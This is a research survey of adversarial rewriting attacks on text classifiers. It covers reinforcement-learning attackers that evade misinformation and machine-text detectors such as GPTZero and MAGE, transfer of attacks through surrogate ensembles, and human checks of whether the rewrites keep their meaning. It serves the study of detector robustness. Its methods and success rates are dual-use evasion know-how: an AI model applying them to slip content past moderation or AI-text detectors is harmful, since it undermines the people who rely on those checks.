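Σ_i (R_i − R̄) ∇ log A_θ(x′_i | x)

where A_θ(x′_i | x) is the probability that the attacker writes x′_i when given x. If four rewrites earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the fourth more likely and the other three less likely. The gradient in this formula is the attacker's own, and the target only has to return scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular version of the method, usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model, which helps to keep the text fluent.

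### Learning the weaknesses of one classifier

In *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) trained an attacker before large language models were common. Their attacker was a recurrent network that could change both words and characters. They first taught it to paraphrase and misspell, using 5 million sentence pairs, and then trained it with a reward that gave a weight of 1 to fooling the target, 0.5 to similarity of meaning and 0.25 to similarity of spelling.

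The targets were two convolutional networks, an older type of classifier. The attack lowered accuracy on long film reviews from 89.95% to 18.5%, and on news topics from 89.11% to about 25%. Without the reward training, the same attacker network lowered accuracy to about 56% and 59%, so the reward training accounted for slightly more than half of each drop. DeepWordBug lowered accuracy to 28% and 30%.

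Three people each labelled 100 of the successful rewrites, and 94.6% of their labels matched the original labels. But they rated the rewrites' similarity to the original texts at only 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy set the two similarity weights close to zero, the rewrites began to drift from the originals. Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't report how many queries the attacker made in training or use.

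*Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents XARELLO, an attacker designed for misinformation detectors that edits existing texts instead of writing whole ones. It is a network built on BERT. For every position in a text, it considers 20 candidate replacements and estimates how much reward each swap will eventually bring. The candidates are BERT's predictions for that position, as in BERT-Attack. The reward is 1 if the swap changes the target's label, and otherwise the amount by which it moves the target's score towards the wrong label. The reward has no similarity term.

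During training, XARELLO makes up to five swaps in a text, starts again from the original up to five times, and then moves to the next text. It goes through the training set 20 times. After training, it attacks unseen texts with its network frozen. The table gives the success rates of these attacks against BERT classifiers, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

| Task | BERT-Attack | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
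|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 77.0% (147) | 86.2% (74) | 99.5% (7) |
| Propaganda | 69.7% (80) | 76.9% (90) | 96.2% (30) |
| Rumours on Twitter | 43.9% (774) | 33.3% (764) | 43.6% (632) |
| Hyperpartisan news | 96.5% (648) | 56.0% (600) | 58.3% (564) |

On fact-checking, training cut the number of queries XARELLO needed by a factor of ten, to about 7. The result was almost the same against the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where trained XARELLO also needed about 7 queries and succeeded on 99.5% of texts. On news articles, training made little difference. An article can fill the whole 512-token window, which gives about 10,000 possible swaps at each step, and five swaps were rarely enough to change the label.

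The altered texts were often poor. Przybyła and colleagues read 67 propaganda examples that had fooled the classifier and found many made-up words, such as "meace" for "menace", because XARELLO often replaced only part of a word. It also changed "spread" to "slow" in a sentence warning that something would continue to spread. Nothing in the reward discouraged such changes.

RL-ATTACK, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also learns replacements for single tokens. The attacker is a BERT model with about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters trained. During an attack, RL-ATTACK ranks the words as TextFooler does and tries up to 40 of the model's suggestions at each of the top three positions. The reward includes a similarity term, but Chen and colleagues saw no clear benefit from tuning its weight and set the weight to zero in the final runs. The limit of three changed tokens is therefore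 the main safeguard against changing the text's meaning.

The researchers tested RL-ATTACK on BERT classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Across three test sets, it left the targets with 0.8% to 2.0% accuracy and used 13 to 16 queries per text. Without training, the same program left them with 2.1% to 5.7% accuracy and used 14 to 32 queries. The gain from training is much smaller than XARELLO's on short texts, partly because the untrained attack had already beaten the target on almost every example. The researchers don't count the training queries for these targets. They argue that these matter little because the attacker trains offline against models that take little compute to run, but that holds only for someone who has a copy of the target or a good surrogate.

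### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text label text as human or machine, and schools and publishers use them to look for undeclared AI writing. Unlike attacks on other targets, rewriting a text with a language model can't change its correct label, because the text is still machine-written even if its meaning changes. A change of meaning can still make the text useless to the person who wanted it.

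A detector gives each text a score, and the number of machine texts it catches depends on the threshold for flagging a text. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags a fixed share of human texts, usually 1%, and report how many machine texts it catches. At 1%, a university that checks 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

An early trained attacker was Dipper, a paraphrasing model that Krishna and colleagues released in 2023. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) reports that Dipper cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a 2023 detector, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a 1% false positive rate. In 2024, Nicks and colleagues trained the text generator itself to avoid detection, using preferences instead of rewards. As *Humanizing the Machine* (2024) describes this method, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, the detector scores both,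 and the program labels the more human-looking answer as preferred. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. This takes a lot of compute for a model with 70 billion parameters, so *Humanizing the Machine* fine-tunes a small model and uses it to steer the large one.

The same training can also make text easier to detect. *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized* (2026) ranks a model's answers by a weighted sum of their quality and the probability, according to the detector, that a machine wrote them.

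AuthorMist is a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. Its reward is 1 minus the detector's machine-written score, with no similarity term, though a small penalty discourages drift from the original model. David and Gervais trained six versions, each against one detector, including commercial services such as GPTZero. AuthorMist still has to query the detector after training, because it generates eight candidates for each passage and keeps the one with the lowest detector score.

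GPTZero missed 4% of the machine-written texts before the attack and 92.33% after the attacker model trained against it rewrote them. The 92.33% figure was not measured at a fixed false-positive rate, and it makes the detector look weaker than it was. GPTZero still gave a random rewritten text a higher machine score than a random human text 79% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the rewrites but also flagged more human texts as machine-written.

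*StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to rewrite machine-generated text so that it evades two detectors. One detector is based on RoBERTa, and the other, Fast-DetectGPT, measures how predictable a text is to a language model. The reward gave evasion a weight of 1 and similarity to the original text a weight of 0.1. The trained model rewrote each text once, without querying the detectors. The test measured detection at a 1% false positive rate on 14,656 machine-generated texts, using four detectors, two of which were not used in training.

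In the table, plain paraphrase means a single rewrite by the untrained model. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) uses a detector to guide the rewriting instead of training the model that rewrites. Here, the detector chose among four candidates. The last column gives a second model's estimate of the probability that the original and the rewrite imply each other.

| Attack | RoBERTa detector | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | MAGE | Average detection | Mutual implication |
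|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 84.3% | 45.0% | 0.991 |
| Plain paraphrase | 11.1% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 72.0% | 28.4% | 0.967 |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 66.6% | 21.7% | 0.965 |
| AuthorMist | 5.6% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 65.1% | 20.3% | 0.829 |
| StealthRL | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 0.316 |

Three of the four detectors missed most machine texts before any attack, so the drop on MAGE, from 84.3% to 8.9%, is the most informative result. But StealthRL's rewrites lost some of the original meaning. Their average embedding similarity to the originals was 0.90, but the estimate of mutual implication fell to 0.316, and a language model judge rated their similarity in meaning at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for plain paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore present the attack as a stress test for detectors and not as a good paraphraser.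 A simple program that replaced a tenth of the characters with lookalikes did nearly as well without training, with 3.4% average detection, though a detector can undo such replacements before classifying the text.

DEPO, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), replaces the fixed weight with a minimum similarity. The attacker maximises evasion subject to an average BERTScore of at least τ = 0.85. After each round of training, the program adjusts the weight on similarity, λ, according to

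λ_new = max(0, λ − η(μ − τ))

where μ is the average similarity of the latest rewrites and η sets the size of the adjustment. If μ falls to 0.80, λ rises and the attacker has to stay closer to the original. If μ is above 0.85, λ falls and the attacker can concentrate on evasion.

An attacker trained only on evasion fooled the MAGE detector on 89.5% of texts but broke the similarity rule. DEPO succeeded on 72.5%, with an average similarity of 0.857. A plain paraphrase had about the same similarity but succeeded on only 3.0%. This suggests that roughly a fifth of the unconstrained attacker's success depended on looser rewriting. These rates use the detector's default threshold of 0.5, so they can't be compared directly with StealthRL's. The similarity rule also applies only to the average, so individual texts may lose much more of their meaning.

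### Paying once or paying per text

If training takes T queries and each later attack takes q, attacking n texts costs

total queries = T + n · q

The published settings give a rough value of T for XARELLO. On fact-checking, it trained on 3,200 texts, 20 times each, with 5 to 25 queries per text each time, which comes to between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. One account limited to 50 posts a day would need at least 17 years to send that many. A thousand accounts could send 320,000 in a week, and Przybyła and colleagues are considering attackers that are large, organised spreaders of misinformation.

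The trained attacker XARELLO uses about 139 fewer queries per fact-checking text than BERT-Attack, so it makes up for the queries used in training after about 2,300 to 11,500 texts. If a prompted loop could do as well with ten queries per text, XARELLO would save fewer than three per text and would need over 100,000 texts to break even. Training has little benefit on news articles, where BERT-Attack succeeds far more often with slightly more queries.

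StealthRL's training went through 10,000 texts three times and produced eight rewrites of each text every time, so it needed detector scores for about 240,000 rewrites. Attacks after training used no queries. Ranganath and Ramesh ran the training detectors on their own machines, so the number of queries was not an obstacle. David and Gervais used commercial services and had to work around rate limits and outages.

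A trained attacker stays useful only while its target keeps the weaknesses it learned to exploit. Przybyła and colleagues say that XARELLO's practical value therefore depends on how often a platform updates its classifier. If monthly updates removed those weaknesses, the attacker would have to reach the break-even point again each month. David and Gervais needed about 16 GPU-hours per detector, or two hours on eight GPUs, and warn that this could make frequent retraining difficult for people with few resources. The XARELLO, RL-ATTACK and StealthRL experiments all kept their targets fixed, so it is uncertain how much extra work an update would create for the attacker. A retrained classifier may well share many weaknesses with its predecessor.

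### Can an attacker learn from labels alone?

All of these attackers trained on scores. David and Gervais argue that labels alone would give an attacker less guidance. A stronger objection is that a yes-or-no reward is too sparse to learn from. If all eight rewrites in a group fail, they all get F = 0, and the attacker learns nothing about how to fool the target from comparing them with the group average. A similarity term makes this worse because the rewards then differ only by how close each rewrite is to the original, so the update teaches the attacker to copy.

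The chance that a group of eight rewrites contains at least one success depends on the success rate before training. If each rewrite independently has a chance p of changing the label, it is 1 − (1 − p)^8. In DEPO's tests, plain paraphrases succeeded against MAGE 3.0% of the time, which gives about 22%. The true share is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the same easy texts, but thousands of groups would still contain some useful feedback. By the same formula, if plain paraphrases fooled the target 10% of the time, more than half the groups would contain a success.

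XARELLO's results on news articles partly support the objection. The attacker rarely succeeded completely during training, and it improved little even though it also received score changes after every swap. It improved a great deal on short texts, where a few swaps often changed the label. A yes-or-no reward would therefore probably work on short texts and weak classifiers but fail on long articles, unless the attacker began with easier examples. Training the same attacker once on scores and once on labels would show how much the missing scores matter.

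## Do the rewritten texts fool classifiers the attacker never queried?

Most of the attacks described so far need the target classifier's outputs, either while rewriting a text or during training. An attacker who can't get those outputs has to write against another classifier and rely on the rewrites also fooling the target. In the one test of this kind with Dynamic Deceptor, most of the rewrites did transfer, but some may have done so because their meaning had changed.

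### What a transfer rate counts

The classifier that the attacker uses to write the texts is the source, and the one that gets them afterwards is the receiver. The transfer rate is usually

transfer rate = rewrites that fool both classifiers / rewrites that fool the source

The denominator of the transfer rate leaves out every text that failed to fool the queried classifier, so an attack that seldom works can still have a transfer rate of 100%.

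*From Insight to Exploit* reports rates of this kind for Dynamic Deceptor, in which a language model guesses why the target made its decision and plans each rewrite around those guesses. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B each served as both attacker and target, and the researchers then gave the successful rewrites to other classifiers that had played no part in the attack. Spam and political statements went to a general-purpose classifier trained on tasksource, a large collection of language tasks, and toxic comments went to a BERT model. Hateful tweets went to a 2017 model by the creators of the tweet dataset, although the paper cites a different hate-speech model elsewhere.

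The last two columns of the table give the share of all attacked texts that fooled both classifiers, which is the transfer rate multiplied by the attack's success rate on the source classifier.

| Task | Transfer from GPT-4o | Transfer from Llama-3-70B | Fooled both, GPT-4o as source | Fooled both, Llama-3-70B as source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 86.27% | 81.96% | 44% | 52% |
| Other spam | 99.30% | 98.90% | 47% | 61% |
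| Hateful or offensive tweets | 100.00% | 100.00% | 97% | 99% |
| Toxic comments | 68.49% | 90.90% | 51% | 78% |
| False political statements | 72.00% | 100.00% | 47% | 100% |

For spam text messages, Dynamic Deceptor fooled GPT-4o on 51.51% of the texts, and 86.27% of those rewrites fooled the receiver:

0.5151 × 0.8627 = 0.444

The percentages match 51 of 99 messages and 44 of those 51, so 44 of the 99 fooled both classifiers. The products for GPT-4o on toxic comments and political statements may be up to four points too high, because the paper gives two different success rates for each.

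The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A spammer with thousands of messages can send only the ones that fooled GPT-4o and expect about 86% of them to get past this receiver. Someone who needs one particular message to get through has about a 44% chance. The 44% is a minimum, since some of the rewrites that failed against GPT-4o might have fooled the receiver anyway.

The receiver recognised only 90.16% of the unaltered spam text messages. If it missed the same share of the 51 originals, about 5 of the 44 apparent successes would have fooled it without rewriting. Excluding those five texts lowers the transfer rate only slightly, from 86% (44 of 51) to 85% (39 of 46). A larger limitation is that each task had only one receiver, and none was a current large model.

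### Transfer of word substitutions

The most detailed measurements of transfer come from older attacks. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) trained 63 classifiers and tested whether examples that fooled one also fooled the others. It used two attacks that replace words with dictionary synonyms. PWWS ranks the words and changes them in order, and the other attack is a genetic search. For each source classifier, the study attacked 1,000 texts and tested 500 of the successful rewrites on the others.

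The table gives average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News. Each row is the type of classifier the attack targeted, and each column is the type tested on the resulting texts. LSTMs and BiLSTMs are older networks that process words in sequence, and CNNs are convolutional networks.

| Source | LSTM | BiLSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
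| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Transfer was highest between models of the same type. Examples written against BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, while those written against LSTMs fooled BERT-type models 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words in a text, so changing a few words is less likely to change the label.

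A raw transfer rate can mislead because some classifiers are easier to fool than others. If 70% of the examples written against model C fool model A and 50% fool model B, C's examples seem to transfer better to A. To check, the researchers trained two copies of each model from different random starting points and measured transfer between the copies, which gives a base rate for each model. If the base rate is 90% for A and 60% for B, C's examples fall 20 points short for A but only 10 points short for B, so they transfer better to B relative to its base rate.

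With this correction, the way a classifier splits text into characters, word pieces or words affected transfer most. For PWWS on AG News, transfer between models that differed only in how they split text fell 28.6 points short of the base rate. The shortfall was 19.7 points when the models differed instead in network type, 8.5 when they differed in word embeddings and 6.6 when they differed in number of layers. The order was the same for the genetic search, but the shortfalls were at most 5 points, so the size of these differences depends heavily on the attack.

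### Attacking several surrogates at once

A text that fools several different surrogates is more likely to fool the real target than one that fools a single surrogate, since the latter may exploit a quirk that no other classifier has. Yuan and colleagues therefore averaged the outputs of a group of classifiers and attacked the average. They used a genetic algorithm to choose the group from a larger pool. It favoured groups where, for every classifier in the pool, examples made against at least one group member often fooled that classifier. Groups of more than six brought little further gain.

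They then turned the group of six into a list of word replacements, which they call HAWR rules. For every possible synonym swap in the training texts, a program calculates how far the swap moves the group's output away from the correct label, then averages the result over all the texts containing the word. To attack a new text, it applies the swaps with the highest averages until it has changed 30% of the words, without ever querying the target. The rules fooled the 63 classifiers on an average of 69.0% of AG News texts and 87.7% of short film reviews. PWWS averaged 69.1% and 92.0%, using about 176 and 98 queries per text. The rules were much less effective against BERT-type models, at 33.0% and 58.3%.

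The averages include the six classifiers used to find the rules. A fairer test used a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and three classifiers that were not used to find the rules. The rules fooled these classifiers on 68.4% to 73.8% of texts, about the same as TextFooler with 24 queries per text.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, try to get more out of a group of surrogates. They criticise the HAWR rules for ignoring the rest of the text, and an earlier attack called Ensemble (2023), which runs TextFooler against several surrogates together, for judging words only by deleting them. Their own attack works as follows:

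1. Choose four surrogates of different types, leaving out the type of the target.
2. Generate many random sets of weights for the surrogates, and pick four sets that differ as much as possible.
3. For one set of weights, delete each word in turn to estimate its importance, and use the estimates to choose an order for replacing the words.
4. Replace words in that order with the synonyms that most lower the surrogates' combined confidence in the correct label. Continue until the distance from the original, presumably the share of words changed, reaches 0.20.
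5. Put back the original words that matter least, one at a time, until the distance is down to 0.15.
6. Save the result, and repeat steps 3 to 5 ten times for each set of weights, which gives about 40 candidates.
7. Rank the candidates and submit the best ten to the target. If any of them fools it, the attack has succeeded.

The combined confidence in step 4 is

δ = Σ_n w_n [p_n(y) − max p_n(y′)]

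where w_n is the weight of surrogate n, p_n(y) is the probability it gives the correct label, and max p_n(y′) is the highest probability it gives any other label. Suppose one surrogate gives the correct label 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1, while another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The differences are 0.8 and −0.4. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, δ is 0.2, so the group still favours the correct label. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9, it is −0.2. Different weights therefore lead the search to different rewrites.

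The ranking in step 7 favours candidates that still fool the surrogates after small changes in wording. The program swaps a few of the changed words for close synonyms and averages the surrogates' confidence over the resulting texts. A candidate that fools the surrogates with only one exact wording probably depends on quirks specific to those models.

The table gives the success rates against BERT. The three attacks that use surrogates could submit ten texts to the target. The last column gives the highest success rate among six attacks that could make 100 queries.

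| Dataset | Ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack | Best with 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack also fooled Google's commercial sentiment service on 75.3% of Yelp reviews and Alibaba's on 64.1%. It fooled prompted language models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5) on 64.4% to 72.9% of Yelp reviews and 32.3% to 41.6% of AG News texts.

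These rates differ from the usual transfer rates in two ways. They are measured over every text that the target had classified correctly, which makes the test harder, but the attacker gets ten tries per text, which makes it easier. If the ten tries on AG News were independent, an 8.5% chance of success on each would be enough to produce the 58.8% success rate. Because the tries are variations on the same text, they probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the true rate for a single try is somewhere between 8.5% and 58.8%. HAWR and Ensemble, as described, each produce one rewrite per text, so they may have gained little from the other nine tries.

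The parts of SEP-Attack designed to improve transfer contributed little. On AG News, the full attack had a success rate of 58.8%, compared with 57.3% with ordinary random weights and 58.4% without the ranking. SEP-Attack's lead over HAWR therefore probably comes from the search in steps 3 to 5 and the number of tries. The 99.1% reported for the full attack in the same test on Yelp may be a copying error, because it matches the IMDB figure and the main results give 93.0% for Yelp. Without the ranking, the Yelp rate was 92.7%, so the ranking seems to help more there only if the 99.1% is correct.

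An attacker who can query the target a few times can fit a surrogate to it. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked the target to label 50 texts. Their program sorted the texts into three groups, based on their content and the target's labels, and trained a small classifier to predict the group. The program then replaced words to fool this classifier and submitted the result to the target once. On GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, this changed the label of 45.53% of texts in a set of emotional tweets and 41.41% of film reviews, on average. Results were clearly worse with Claude as the surrogate. The labels were fine-grained (the reviews had five, from very negative to very positive) and any change counted as a success, so some successes may have moved a review by only one grade.

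### Old examples and newer models

Adversarial texts can also fool classifiers other than the one they were written against. Xu and colleagues compared PromptAttack with an existing collection of texts written against BERT-type models, so the ones in the collection that fooled GPT-3.5 had transferred to it. On the task of spotting duplicate questions, the collection succeeded 14.76% of the time, compared with 39.61% for PromptAttack.

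*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) tested this collection, along with task instructions altered to fool surrogate models, on successive versions of GPT-3.5. The newer versions were not reliably harder to fool. With altered instructions on film-review sentences, accuracy was 55.6% for the June 2023 version, 3.8% for November 2023 and 43.0% for January 2024. The November result is little evidence of the attack's strength, because that version scored only 18.9% on unaltered input and often ignored the required answer format. The other two scored 87.4% and 74.2% on unaltered input, so the attack reduced their accuracy by 36% and 42% respectively. These figures are for changes to the instructions, which someone posting on a forum can't make. Later additions to the study found no steady improvement across three versions of GPT-4o either.

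### Why do adversarial texts transfer?

One explanation for why attacks transfer is that classifiers learn the same surface cues, often from the same training data. If "brilliant" appears mostly in positive reviews and "brainy" only in negative ones, any classifier trained on those reviews may treat the two words differently, although a dictionary lists them as synonyms. Attacks should then transfer best between classifiers with similar training, and an attacker should be able to find useful word swaps in the training data without using a classifier.

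Yuan and colleagues tested the second prediction. They ranked synonym swaps by how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training texts, using

PMI(w, z) = p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z))

where p(w, z) is the probability of finding word w in a text with label z. The ratio is 1 when the word and the label are unrelated, and higher when they occur together more often than chance would predict. The best swaps replace a word associated with the correct label by one associated with another label. These rules fooled the 63 classifiers on 39.6% of AG News texts and 79.0% of short film reviews on average, with no queries and no surrogate. For BERT-type models, which have also learned from a great deal of other text, the figures were 19.7% and 45.1%.

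This is good evidence for shared cues, though it doesn't show how much of the effect they explain. The rules could change up to 30% of the words, and the researchers didn't report how often random synonyms would have worked as well. SEP-Attack's results also fit the explanation, since it did less well on the commercial services and prompted language models than on BERT, which was presumably trained on the same texts as the surrogates.

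Rewrites may also transfer because some texts lie close to the boundary between labels for every classifier. Those texts are easy to get misclassified even if the classifiers share no particular weakness. Suppose half of 100 texts are easy, and a rewrite fools any given classifier 90% of the time if the text is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. The attack fools the source on 45 easy texts and 5 hard ones. About 41 of those 50 rewrites would also fool the receiver, a transfer rate of 82%, even if the two classifiers' errors were otherwise unrelated. These numbers are close to the real ones for spam text messages, so a high transfer rate doesn't by itself show that two classifiers have learned the same cues.

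Several results suggest that some texts are easier to attack than others. *From Insight to Exploit* found that different attacks succeeded on largely the same texts, and concludes that some samples are inherently more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found that making five tries instead of one raised their success rate on the emotional tweets from 45.53% to 69.43%. If the tries had been independent and all the texts equally vulnerable, the rate would have risen to about 95%. The gap suggests that some texts resisted most of the attempts, although the five candidates for each text may also have been very similar.

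But the texts in the Deceptors' experiment were probably not close to the decision boundary for GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, because PromptAttack, which mostly makes small changes, almost never fooled either model on the same texts. If the rewrites transferred because these texts were easy to attack, they must have been easy to attack with a thorough rewrite rather than with a typo or a synonym.

The explanation of transfer that reflects worst on the attacker is that the rewrite changed the text's meaning, so any good classifier would change its answer. If so, transfer should be high even between very different classifiers, and people should often give the rewrites a new label. The Deceptors' results fit the first prediction well. Their rewrites transferred from large prompted models to small classifiers of a different type at rates of 68% to 100%. In Yuan and colleagues' AG News tests, word substitutions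 transferred at a rate of at most 68%, even between closely related models.

The published examples also suggest that some rewrites removed what the classifiers were meant to detect. For one hateful tweet, the planning model gave instructions to remove the offensive language and make the text respectful. The rewrite replaced the insult with a neutral word, so a classifier that no longer calls the tweet hateful is probably right. In a political example, a claim that a congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee became a claim that he had supported it, which could be true even if the original was false. The spam rewrites often left out links and phone numbers. The researchers suggest that a spammer could put them back, but didn't test whether the classifiers would then catch the message. SEP-Attack's single-word replacements can also change the meaning. In one example, "organisation" became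 "organisms", and no human judges checked the results.

Rewriting doesn't change the correct label of machine-written text, so a changed label can't explain why the rewrites fool other detectors. StealthRL evaded MAGE, a detector not used in its training, far more often than a plain paraphrase did, so most of the texts were not easy to disguise. The most likely explanation is that the detectors rely on some of the same cues. For the Deceptors, changed meaning probably explains much of the perfect transfer on hateful tweets and some of the transfer on the other tasks.

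### The experiment that would separate them

Yuan and colleagues varied the source and the receiver independently, but only for word substitution and for models that are now more than five years old. In the Deceptors' transfer test, the attacker and the source were always the same model, so we can't tell whether a rewrite transfers because of the model that wrote it or the classifier it was written against. A fuller experiment would have several attacker models write against several sources and test every rewrite on several receivers. No such experiment with language-model attackers seems to have appeared by October 2026.

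It would also need two kinds of control text. Plain paraphrases, written without any feedback, would show how many texts change label after almost any rewriting. Rewrites that failed against the source would show whether fooling the source makes a text more likely to fool the receiver. If they fool the receiver about as often as the successful rewrites do, the source's feedback adds nothing. People who don't know which texts fooled which classifier would have to label the rewrites. The code and data for the Deceptors are public, so a small version with the existing receivers would need little computing, and most of the work would be the human labelling.

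## Does the rewritten text still mean the same thing?

An attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the rewritten text. Suppose a moderation classifier flags an insult, and a language model rewrites it as a polite complaint. If the classifier lets the complaint through, the experiment counts a success, even though the classifier judged both texts correctly. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked whether the rewritten texts kept their meaning.

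A rewrite can also change the text's message without changing its correct label. If an attack turns a glowing review of one film into a glowing review of another, both are positive, but the second is useless to whoever wrote the first. In fact-checking, changing one digit of a date can make a true claim false, even though the two versions look almost identical.

### How people judged word substitutions

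The first careful checks were on attacks that swap single words. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and an older attack that searches with a genetic algorithm. The researchers took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and paid ten online workers to compare each one with its original. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers considered the meaning preserved if the average rating was at least 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

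The wording of the question affects how people judge whether a rewrite kept its meaning. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words. In one successful attack on a film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, and most readers would probably also call the new version negative.

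Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. A replacement word had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the new text had to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original text. A grammar checker rejected any swap that introduced an error. The table compares the two settings, with BERT as the target.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
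|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Such strict limits also reject some good synonyms, so some of the lost successes may have been valid. The true rate of valid successes probably lies between the two settings.

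In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested more attacks with more people. They ran nine word-substitution attacks on classifiers of film and business reviews and showed the altered reviews to 378 adults. Each participant first labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, one at a time and without seeing the other version. Participants later compared four altered reviews with the originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

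| Attack | Participants gave the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| Improved genetic attack | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.86% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.78% | – |

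The three attacks that use a masked language model, BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, were among the four with the lowest rates. Participants labelled the texts from BAE and CLARE only slightly better than chance.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would label 28.14% of the altered texts differently from the originals. But participants also gave the "wrong" label to 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. For TextFooler and three other attacks, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant.

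TextFooler did badly in one study and fairly well in the other, partly because the questions were different. A review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly positive. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked about meaning, and TextFooler's average on that question was 2.47, between "somehow" and "almost". The label is enough to judge an attack on a sentiment classifier, but someone spreading a particular false claim also needs that claim to survive the rewriting.

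Changing fewer words doesn't guarantee a valid text. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words changed and whether people gave the original label, though texts with more changes preserved less of the meaning. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports an attack on news-topic texts that changed only 6.2% of the words. In the researchers' own human evaluation, the altered texts scored 0.86 for similarity to the originals, but volunteers labeled only 77% of them correctly.

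Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the attacked reviews and 21.43% of the unaltered ones. Morris and colleagues had earlier found similar rates for TextFooler, at 57.0% and 18.6%. Both studies used only reviews for these tests, and the reviews in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study had at most 50 words, so the figures may differ for news articles or spam.

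### What people preferred in TREPAT's rewrites

Language models should preserve meaning better than attacks that only swap in synonyms, because they can rephrase a whole clause. In a small human test of LLM-Attack, which used a language model to supply synonyms, people gave the altered reviews their original label almost as often as they did unaltered reviews. This result supports the expectation, but LLM-Attack changed only single words.

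Przybyła and colleagues carried out the most detailed human comparison for TREPAT, an attack that builds its changes from a language model's rephrasings. They randomly sampled 350 texts that both TREPAT and the best word-substitution attack had altered successfully. Two linguists saw each original with the two altered versions, labelled A and B in random order, with the changes highlighted. They chose which version better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. They could also answer "both" or "neither", but the percentages below exclude those answers.

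| Task | Texts in sample | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 63.57% | 52.52% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 65.82% | 40.48% |
| Rumours on Twitter | 41 | 69.44% | 51.52% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 44 | 75.00% | 59.38% |

The linguists preferred TREPAT for preserving meaning on all four tasks. In one propaganda sentence, TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", while BERT-Attack replaced the name of the newspaper, the Guardian, with the word "forward". The results for naturalness were nearly even, but on fact-checking the linguists preferred the word substitutions. TREPAT sometimes repeated itself on that task, for example by describing a film as "american" twice in one phrase.

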